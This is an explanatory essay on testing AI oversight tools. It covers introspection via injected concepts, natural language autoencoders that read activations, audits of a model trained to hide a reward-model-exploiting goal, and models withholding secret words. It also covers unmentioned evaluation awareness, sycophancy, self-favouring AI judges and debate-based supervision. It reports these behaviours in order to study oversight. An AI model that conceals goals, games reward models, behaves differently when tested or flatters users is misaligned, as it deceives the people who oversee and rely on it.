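Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, Lindsey added a multiple of v to the activations in one layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model's answer was coherent, reported an injection, and named the concept. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have noticed the concept in its own writing.

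Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported injected concepts in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts. In 100 control trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one. By the rule for error-free tests, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Even at that rate, a correct report after an injection would be at least six times as likely as a false alarm without one.

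A denial is much weaker evidence. If researchers inject a thought in half of all trials, and the model misses 80% of the injected thoughts but never reports one that isn't there, then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%, of its denials are wrong. In one trial, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

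The 20% figure is also a best case, because Lindsey tried many layers and strengths and reported the rate for the most effective ones. An overseer could not tune a naturally occurring state in this way.

Lindsey considered whether the model succeeded only because injecting a concept made it more likely to say yes. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. Lindsey also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt let it choose a topic to discuss even if it detected nothing. These controls support the claim that the reports depended on the injected activity, but not the other things the models said, such as that a thought felt "overly intense", because there was no known answer to check those against.

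Later experiments found the effect in models from other companies, though its size varied with the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), some of whose researchers also work at Anthropic, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. The model gave no false alarms with several prompts, but it gave some false alarms and fewer correct detections when the prompt asked only whether it noticed anything unusual. A version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of real ones. Its hit rate was higher than Claude's, but its reports were uninformative because it claimed detections about as often without an injection as with one.

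The same researchers removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, because they suspected it was leading the model to deny having thoughts. Detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. A fingerprint examiner who accepts less similarity as a match faces the same tradeoff. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in three other open models, but found that including background information about introspection in the prompt could help one model and harm another. It reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An error rate from these experiments therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

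Lindsey acknowledges that injecting thoughts puts a model in a situation unlike anything in its training or normal use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. When a model explains why it refused a user's request, for example, no experimenter has inserted the reason at a chosen strength in a chosen layer.

### Turning internal activity into words

Another approach is to train a separate model to describe the activations, so that the overseer does not have to rely on what the target chooses to say. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced one such system, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. It has two parts, both adapted from the target model. A verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and a reconstructor tries to recover the original numbers from the English alone. Training rewards both parts for reducing the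 average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

Here h is the original activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means perfect recovery. Their systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

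The score needs no human labels, so developers can train the system on any text. But a description scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, even if the description is false. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what that activation does.

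*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a model to score how well the true account of an activation and rival accounts fitted it. When the rivals described activations from other conversations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, it scored higher in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. A monitor with a perfect record on the first task could therefore be of little use for the second, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

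Some claims in the descriptions are about the text the target was reading, and these are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of them were false and that this share stayed roughly flat through training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes. It is harder to say whether this advice works for claims about the target's reasoning, since the researchers could check only claims about the text.

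In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser learned to give vague, heavily hedged descriptions, in effect answering "inconclusive". Using the reward only briefly at the end of training worked better.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

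Models that keep secrets allow a more direct test of whether these descriptions reveal what a model knows. In a 2025 study, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to withhold particular facts and compared methods for extracting them. Bazzani and Mossing adapted one of their tasks, in which a model withholds a secret word such as "ship" or "moon". They gave a description of the model's activations to a second model, which had three guesses at the word.

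The result depended on which part of the reply and which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions taken at the start of the model's reply mentioned the secret far more often than those taken anywhere else. For six of the words, activations from an early layer revealed the secret more reliably than those from the layer they had trained the system on. If a description does not mention a secret, the model may have none, or the auditor may have read the wrong layer or the wrong word.

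Bazzani and Mossing also tested knowledge that nobody had planted. They took blog posts, old books and English essays with records of the blogger's age, the book's historical period and the essayist's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to work out each fact, using 32 different wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it gave more accurate answers from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations apparently contained information that the model had not used when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the same questions could not show whether the method draws out hidden knowledge from a stronger model.

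Results on all of the researchers' tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, the reconstruction score was still rising, but the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to math problems. A developer who judged progress by the reconstruction score would have kept training and ended up with a less useful tool.

### Finding the hidden goal again

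Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the invented Oxford study, this time using an AI auditor that could not see the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of runs when it could read the descriptions. Without them, it did so in less than 3% of runs, even when it had other tools for examining the model's activations. Some descriptions included explicit statements that the model was exploiting known biases in reward models.

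An improvement from under 3% to around 12% is useful if an auditor can run many investigations and check the leads. But the result comes from one model, with no models without the goal for comparison. Earlier work had also found signs of the goal in a layer near the middle of the model, so the researchers trained the system to read that layer. When they trained it to read a later one, the descriptions did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not already know the answer might well have chosen the later layer, which is where the team's other systems worked.

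The researchers also added a rule to the grader they had taken from earlier research, because they thought it gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model. Two of them marked 22 reports by hand and refined the grader until its marks matched theirs, then used that version unchanged on every run. Settling the rules before the final scoring is good practice, but people with no stake in the tool would have been better judges of what deserved credit.

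Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that models do not mention. Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers had no ground truth and checked whether signs of awareness became more common where they expected them to. The signs were more frequent in tests than in real use, and usually less frequent when the researchers made a test more realistic. They also became more frequent when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and less frequent when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks would give the same results if the activations represented something simpler, such as how artificial a prompt looks.

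The comparison with real use gives something close to a false positive rate. The system flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the true rate for this kind of work could be as high as 12%. Anthropic reports that the system flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's public website, compared with 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

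### Planted facts and natural ones

All these planted-answer tests rely on the assumption that a tool which finds planted facts will also find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may not hold, because they gave each model its behaviour through brief specialised training, which earlier research had found changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to find. In one respect, though, planted behaviours could be harder to find than natural faults, because the researchers had trained their models not to admit to them, whereas many natural faults are accidents that models have not been trained to conceal.

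Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested natural behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*, using prompt edits as another source of ground truth. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI investigator pick out strange responses. The investigator then edited the prompt and ran it again to see which changes made the strange behaviour disappear.

In one case, Gemma misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Nobody had planted the fault, but the experiment established that the names affected how often it occurred.

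The researchers then described such edits to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked whether each one would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the change was 15 points or less. They always gave Opus 4.8 the original conversation, and in some conditions they also gave it one of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

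None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. Some of the tools' outputs improved individual predictions, but others misled the predictor or left out information it needed.

This is a serious warning about relying on planted-answer tests, but the two kinds of test also differ in what the tools must find. An auditor looking for a planted goal needs to discover a theme, such as reward-model bias. Karvonen and colleagues asked about cause and effect, and the autoencoder's descriptions stated the relevant causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness with planted facts when they gave Qwen misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and tried to tell from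 its activations whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Better versions of the autoencoder did not help with this, although they helped with most other tasks. The tools may therefore be poor at identifying causes, whether the behaviour is planted or natural. Testing them on themes that nobody planted would help show whether they struggle with causes or with natural behaviour.

Researchers who use planted facts have responded to the objection. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which method of planting best imitates the faults of future models, and recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways. Anthropic calls its auditing game a "toy model" of misalignment and, before fully trusting what the descriptions suggest, tries to confirm it with independent methods.

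The company's tool also helped explain a natural fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language long before it began writing in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence that the tool can produce correct leads about natural faults. To learn how often it does, the researchers would also have to count the leads that failed.

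### Medical cases with a known diagnosis

Medicine provides many difficult test questions that researchers don't have to invent. A patient arrives with puzzling symptoms, doctors order tests, and a biopsy or the later course of the illness may reveal the diagnosis. Researchers can then hide the diagnosis and ask someone else to work through the case.

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, this way in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts and diagnoses patients step by step (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

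The conditions of the comparison matter. In an earlier version of the study, which Microsoft published in 2025, the system solved about 85% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 generalist doctors solved 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that those doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues, so the rules of the test may explain some of the gap. Generalists would also normally refer many such patients to a specialist, so their score does not show the best that doctors can achieve.

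The journal's cases have a clear strength by the forensic standard because they cover many different patients and diseases. This makes them much closer to independent trials than hundreds of runs on 14 behaviours are.

The false positive rate is harder to judge. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the system named the right disease. It does not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had a minor complaint or nothing wrong. The journal's cases are especially poor for measuring this, because editors choose them for being unusual. A doctor who always suspected something rare would do better on them than in a village surgery, where this habit would lead to many unnecessary tests.

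The journal also publishes the diagnosis with each case, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. Microsoft designed both the system and the study. Peer review at *Science* provides some outside scrutiny, but a hospital that wanted to rely on the system would have good reason to test it on its own unpublished cases.

Tests with simulated patients also leave out part of the work of diagnosis. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the system achieved its accuracy and lower estimated testing costs under controlled simulation. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or get worse while waiting for a result.

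Natural cases also have a selection problem that planted ones avoid. Researchers can only use cases in which somebody eventually established the answer, just as DNA could only correct convictions in which someone had kept the evidence. The test therefore excludes patients whose illness no doctor ever identified, although a hospital would most like a second opinion on those patients.

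## Second opinions and shared errors

When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer can ask a second expert. Hospitals do this for puzzling illnesses, and fingerprint laboratories do it in the verification step of ACE-V, when a second examiner checks an identification. AI developers often have one model check another's work. Agreement is good evidence only if the second expert would probably have objected to a wrong answer. After an FBI examiner wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings, three more examiners endorsed the mistake.

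### The Mayfield case

Bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 200 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images of them to the FBI through Interpol. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI searched databases covering more than 47 million people. For one print, the search of the criminal file returned 20 candidates, and Brandon Mayfield ranked fourth by similarity score. His prints were on file from a teenage arrest for burglary, which never led to a conviction. An examiner decided that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger and, following the laboratory's usual practice, stopped comparing it with the other candidates.

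FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. A unit chief gave the prints to a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew the first examiner's conclusion and agreed with it. The unit chief agreed too, although the upper left part of the print did not correspond to Mayfield's finger and gave him "heartburn from the get-go". He accepted the first examiner's explanation that this part came from a separate touch. Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but they ran out of time and gave no formal opinion.

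On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was "negativo". Two days later, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court appointed an independent expert, who agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

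The Office of the Inspector General found that Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints were unusually alike. Ten of the points (places where a ridge ends or splits) that the FBI had used to identify Mayfield also matched Daoud's print. Searching a large database makes such a coincidence more likely. After finding these ten points, the examiners began to see others in the murky parts of the print, guided by what they saw in Mayfield's clear one. They believed they had found at least 15 points in common, so a rule requiring 12, as some countries have, would not have stopped them from declaring a match.

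Several members of an expert panel that the FBI convened thought the verification was "tainted" because the verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Office of the Inspector General was less sure, because the verifier declined an interview and had not been required to record his reasoning, and because the court's expert made the same mistake without any pressure to support a colleague. But the court had asked this expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert also knew the earlier conclusion. The expert's agreement suggests that the error could happen without loyalty to colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the error could happen without knowledge of the earlier conclusion.

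The examiners did not know that Mayfield was Muslim when they identified him, but by the time the Spanish police objected, they knew this and that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

### Experiments on context

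Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the FBI's mistake to test whether expectations can change an expert's decision. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that he or she had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, but described it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. The examiners did not know that this was a test (Pacific Standard, *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*). Only one still declared a match, according to The Psychologist. Three said that the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

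Five people is a very small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. When Ulery and colleagues retested examiners without giving them misleading information, the examiners changed about 11% of their identifications. If each of the five had an 11% chance of changing an identification, the probability that at least four would do so is about 1 in 1,500. A more serious limitation is that the suggestion was extreme, since examiners are seldom told that a pair of prints is a famous mistake.

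Dror and Charlton therefore ran a second experiment with more ordinary information. They gave six experienced examiners eight sets of prints each, according to slides published by the National Academies. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. There were at most 48 judgements, so no more than eight changed. Since examiners change about 10% of definite conclusions on an ordinary retest, the second experiment is much weaker evidence than the first.

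Evidence from other fields has since accumulated. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that counted 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, showing an influence of confirmation bias. The problem is therefore widespread, but this count does not measure how large it is. Some experiments have found little effect. In 2008 Hall and Player gave 70 fingerprint examiners the same print and told some that it came from a murder and others from a forgery. About half of the murder group said the information had affected their analysis, but the two groups reached similar conclusions.

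### Hiding the expected answer

After the Mayfield case, the Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer that conclusion from the request, so the laboratory also has to send some exclusions and inconclusive results. Blind verification can catch false identifications, the most harmful errors. In the 2025 fingerprint study by Hicklin and colleagues, second examiners repeated none of the false identifications, though they repeated 15% of the false exclusions.

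The same review recommended that examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's. They may revise their notes during the comparison, but the revisions remain visible. In a 2015 experiment with 170 examiners, Ulery and colleagues found that examiners added or deleted features after seeing the second print in 90.3% of identifications. Many of these changes were probably corrections, since a clear print can help an examiner interpret a smudged one. But in the experiment's only false identification, the examiner had added almost all the corresponding features during the comparison.

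Some background information is useful to an examiner, so a laboratory has to decide what to withhold. Thompson considers a fact relevant if it changes how likely the examiner would be to observe the same features, either if the prints came from one person or if they came from two. An examiner should know that a print came from a curved surface, because curvature can distort it. A confession is irrelevant because it has no effect on the ridges.

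Information such as a confession can make examiners more accurate, since most people who confess are guilty. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent counterargument to withholding such information from them. But the jury also hears about the confession, so if it made the examiner lean towards an identification, the jury will count the same evidence twice. Thompson calculates that lowering the threshold for an identification by a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halves the value of the testimony.

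### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that two checkers each make errors in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each checker's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the checkers always fail on the same cases. With a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 3.1% of cases, about 12 times as many as with independent errors.

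| Correlation between errors | Both checkers wrong | Share of the first checker's errors on which the second is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 2.2% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

An error passes unnoticed only if both checkers make the same one. If they name two different innocent people, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. But when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they always give the same answer.

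Checkers can share errors without communicating, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose two examiners work separately, and each errs on 1% of easy cases and 41% of hard ones. If a tenth of cases are hard, each has an overall error rate of 5%. But both are wrong in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. Blind verification stops the first opinion from influencing the second, but both examiners can still misjudge the same misleading pair of prints.

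### Shared errors among AI models

Language models learn from overlapping text and often through similar training, which can lead them to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

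Models may agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong options mislead people as well as models. The cause makes little difference to an overseer who relies on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but an overseer without the answers could not have known which model to believe.

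Even unanimous agreement can be much weaker evidence than it appears. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been expected to be right on 99.99%. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

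The formula for repeated test cases also gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models choosing the better of two responses:

| Study | Panel | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
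| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the correlation between their errors was 0.60. A majority vote of the three models was right on 68% of those questions, slightly less than their average of 71%.

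Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If 3% of labels were wrong and judges made independent errors on 5% of questions, their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed their estimate for the ten small-model judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own. Wrong labels inflate the correlation more when judges are accurate, so the figure of 0.56 could be too high.

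### AI judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect the grades models give each other. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong. This is a serious problem for an overseer who wants to use a trusted, weaker model to check a stronger one.

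*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the grades that nine AI judges gave 39 models with the models' scores on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher grades to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

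An AI judge may favour answers from its own model family simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, accounted for this by comparing how different judges treated the same model's answers. Across four model families, a judge from the same family gave an answer 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Judges tended to support text they could easily predict, and this tendency was associated with much of the difference.

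Hiding the author's name does not stop models from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 of the questions, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The models were probably responding to style or content, which remain when names are removed. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the experiment cannot show whose rankings were more accurate.

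AI judges may also too readily confirm a model's self-reports. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. An overseer with only the AI ratings could have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

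### Agreeing with the user

A user's question often reveals the answer the user expects, much as a detective's remarks can reveal whom the police suspect. To test how models respond when that expectation is wrong, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered problems from advanced mathematics competitions so that the statements were plausible but false, then asked models to prove them (*BrokenMath*, 2025). GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

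Users can also push a model to change an answer it has already given. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine, then contradicted their answers. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5%. The models in both experiments are out of date, so these figures are not estimates for current ones.

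Switching to the right answer is an improvement, but it does not make the model a useful check on the user. Suppose a user is right 90% of the time and the model always agrees. The model will also be right 90% of the time, but its agreement is not evidence that the user is right, because it would have agreed even if the user had been wrong. Similarly, if a fingerprint examiner relies on a suspect's confession, a jury cannot treat the examiner's conclusion as independent evidence.

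### Checking an AI report again

Blind verification is easier with AI than with people. An overseer can open a new session that contains the evidence and the question, but not the first model's conclusion or the user's opinion. There are no colleagues to protect, and the new session includes nothing from the earlier discussion unless someone supplies it. As in a fingerprint laboratory, the overseer should also submit cases in which the first model found nothing, so that a request to check does not imply that it found something.

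Developers can measure how much a hint about the expected answer sways a model by asking it the same question in two separate sessions, with opposite hints. No laboratory can do this cleanly with a human examiner, who may remember the case. Developers should also test whether a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are shown in reverse order. Awuni and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. An overseer should treat a verdict that changes with the order as inconclusive.

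The forensic practice of recording features first can also be adapted to AI review. Before a model receives another system's report, it can list the relevant evidence and what would justify each conclusion. The overseer can then see whether the model's standards changed after it received the reported answer. Finding out whether this also makes the model more accurate would require a separate known-answer test.

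A second copy of the same model can expose answers that vary by chance, but it is a poor substitute for a second examiner because it tends to fail on the same cases. Retraining the model from a different random starting point helps only a little. When Hossain and colleagues added a model retrained this way to a panel, it contributed the equivalent of 0.11 independent judges.

Choosing a model from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors either. In the same experiments, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with each other. Leading and small models shared far fewer errors, with an average correlation of 0.07, but the small models were less accurate. A panel of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

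A different source of evidence can be more useful than another opinion on the same evidence. The Spanish police settled the Mayfield dispute by finding the man who had left the print, and DNA testing revealed wrong hair matches that a second examiner with a microscope might have repeated. For an AI report, the overseer might rerun an experiment or change a prompt to see whether the reported cause has the predicted effect. Having AI systems argue opposite sides helps less if neither system detects the flaw in the report.

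When only second opinions are available, the overseer can use cases with known answers to measure how often the checkers are wrong on the same case. Even 100 cases are informative. If two checkers each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, there is about a 78% chance that they will never both be wrong on the same case in that set. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is about 4%.

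## Debate and other proposals for supervising stronger AI

A second AI system may share the first one's mistakes, but an overseer can give it a reason to look for them. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed doing this through debate. Two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges which answer is right. Like debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, both proposed the same year, try to replace a judgement too hard for the overseer with easier ones.

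### A debate about 1,024 patient files

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its 1,024 patient files record a late diagnosis. The true number is 290. AI system A answers 310, and AI system B answers 290. The judge has time to read only one file.

The judge asks A to divide its total between the first 512 files and the last 512. A says 160 and 150. B has counted 140 and 150, so it disputes the first figure. A must then divide the 160 between two groups of 256 files, and so on. If A's figure for a group is too high, its figure for at least one half of that group must also be too high, so B always has something to dispute. After ten rounds, they are arguing about whether a single file records a late diagnosis. The judge reads the file and finds that it does not, as B said.

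This shows that 310 is wrong, but not that 290 is right. If B's total had also been wrong, A could have challenged it in the same way. A judge who picked a file at random would probably have learned nothing. If A had miscounted 20 files, the judge would have had about a 2% chance of picking one of them.

The debate worked because the judge could read the last file correctly and B knew which half of each group A had miscounted. It also helped that the parts combined by simple addition. Many questions that overseers care about lack at least one of these features.

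### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to an AI assistant, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The new model becomes the assistant for the next round, so the person can attempt a harder question.

Amplification has no opponent to look for errors, so the person has to split the question into the right parts and recognise a bad answer to any of them. Small chances of error also compound. If an answer depends on 100 parts and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

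Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses AI to help people rate the work of other AI. Someone who cannot assess a large computer program alone might ask one model to summarise it and another to search it for bugs. Developers use the person's ratings to train a better model, which then helps people rate harder work. This method assumes that people can judge the helpers' work more easily than they could judge the program.

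Some evidence supports this assumption. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments in which criticisms written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their work was also harder to criticise, so as models grow, their skill as critics may not keep up with the difficulty of criticising their work.

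In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, point out that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some parts of AI safety research, such as how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another. Splitting up the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it unresolved how often that is true.

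### Why an honest debater was expected to win

Supporters of debate expect lying to be harder than exposing a lie. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true answers should have an advantage because someone defending a false answer may have to contradict themselves or use faulty reasoning. The paper's experiments also suggest that this advantage may shrink, since the truth helped AI persuaders less than human ones, possibly because the AI systems were more persuasive whichever side they took.

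Irving and colleagues also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in a class called PSPACE (summarised in *The Oversight Game*, 2025). Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows within the same kind of limit, even if the computation takes far longer than any judge could wait.

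One such question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. On a large board, a judge could never examine every possible continuation. But if two perfect players argue opposite answers by playing the game out, the one with the right answer will win, and the judge only has to see who won.

Real debaters cannot play perfectly. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with exponentially more computing power. Their design does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that no one can find the flaw.

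Suppose A presents a 1,000-step argument that a bridge design is safe. B has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step is at fault. If one step is faulty and B challenges a step at random, B has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing it, so the judge will almost certainly find the challenged step sound and side with A. A can win this way without knowing where the flaw is. The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because some correct conclusions need them.

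In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover splits a claim into parts, and the estimator states how likely each part is to be true. The prover can then dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate moves on to that part. An estimator that doubts the bridge argument can express its doubt by assigning a slightly lower probability to many steps, without having to find the bad one. The researchers proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts do not overturn the conclusion.

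The bridge argument shows why the proof needs this condition. If each of the 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. A dishonest estimator could defeat a sound argument by taking 0.1% off the probability of every step, and the prover would struggle to show that any single figure was wrong. The proof does not cover true conclusions supported only by fragile arguments.

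### Experiments with human and AI judges

In 2021 Cotra suggested testing these methods with an approach called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed the following year. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. Non-experts work on the task with the model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts' answers.
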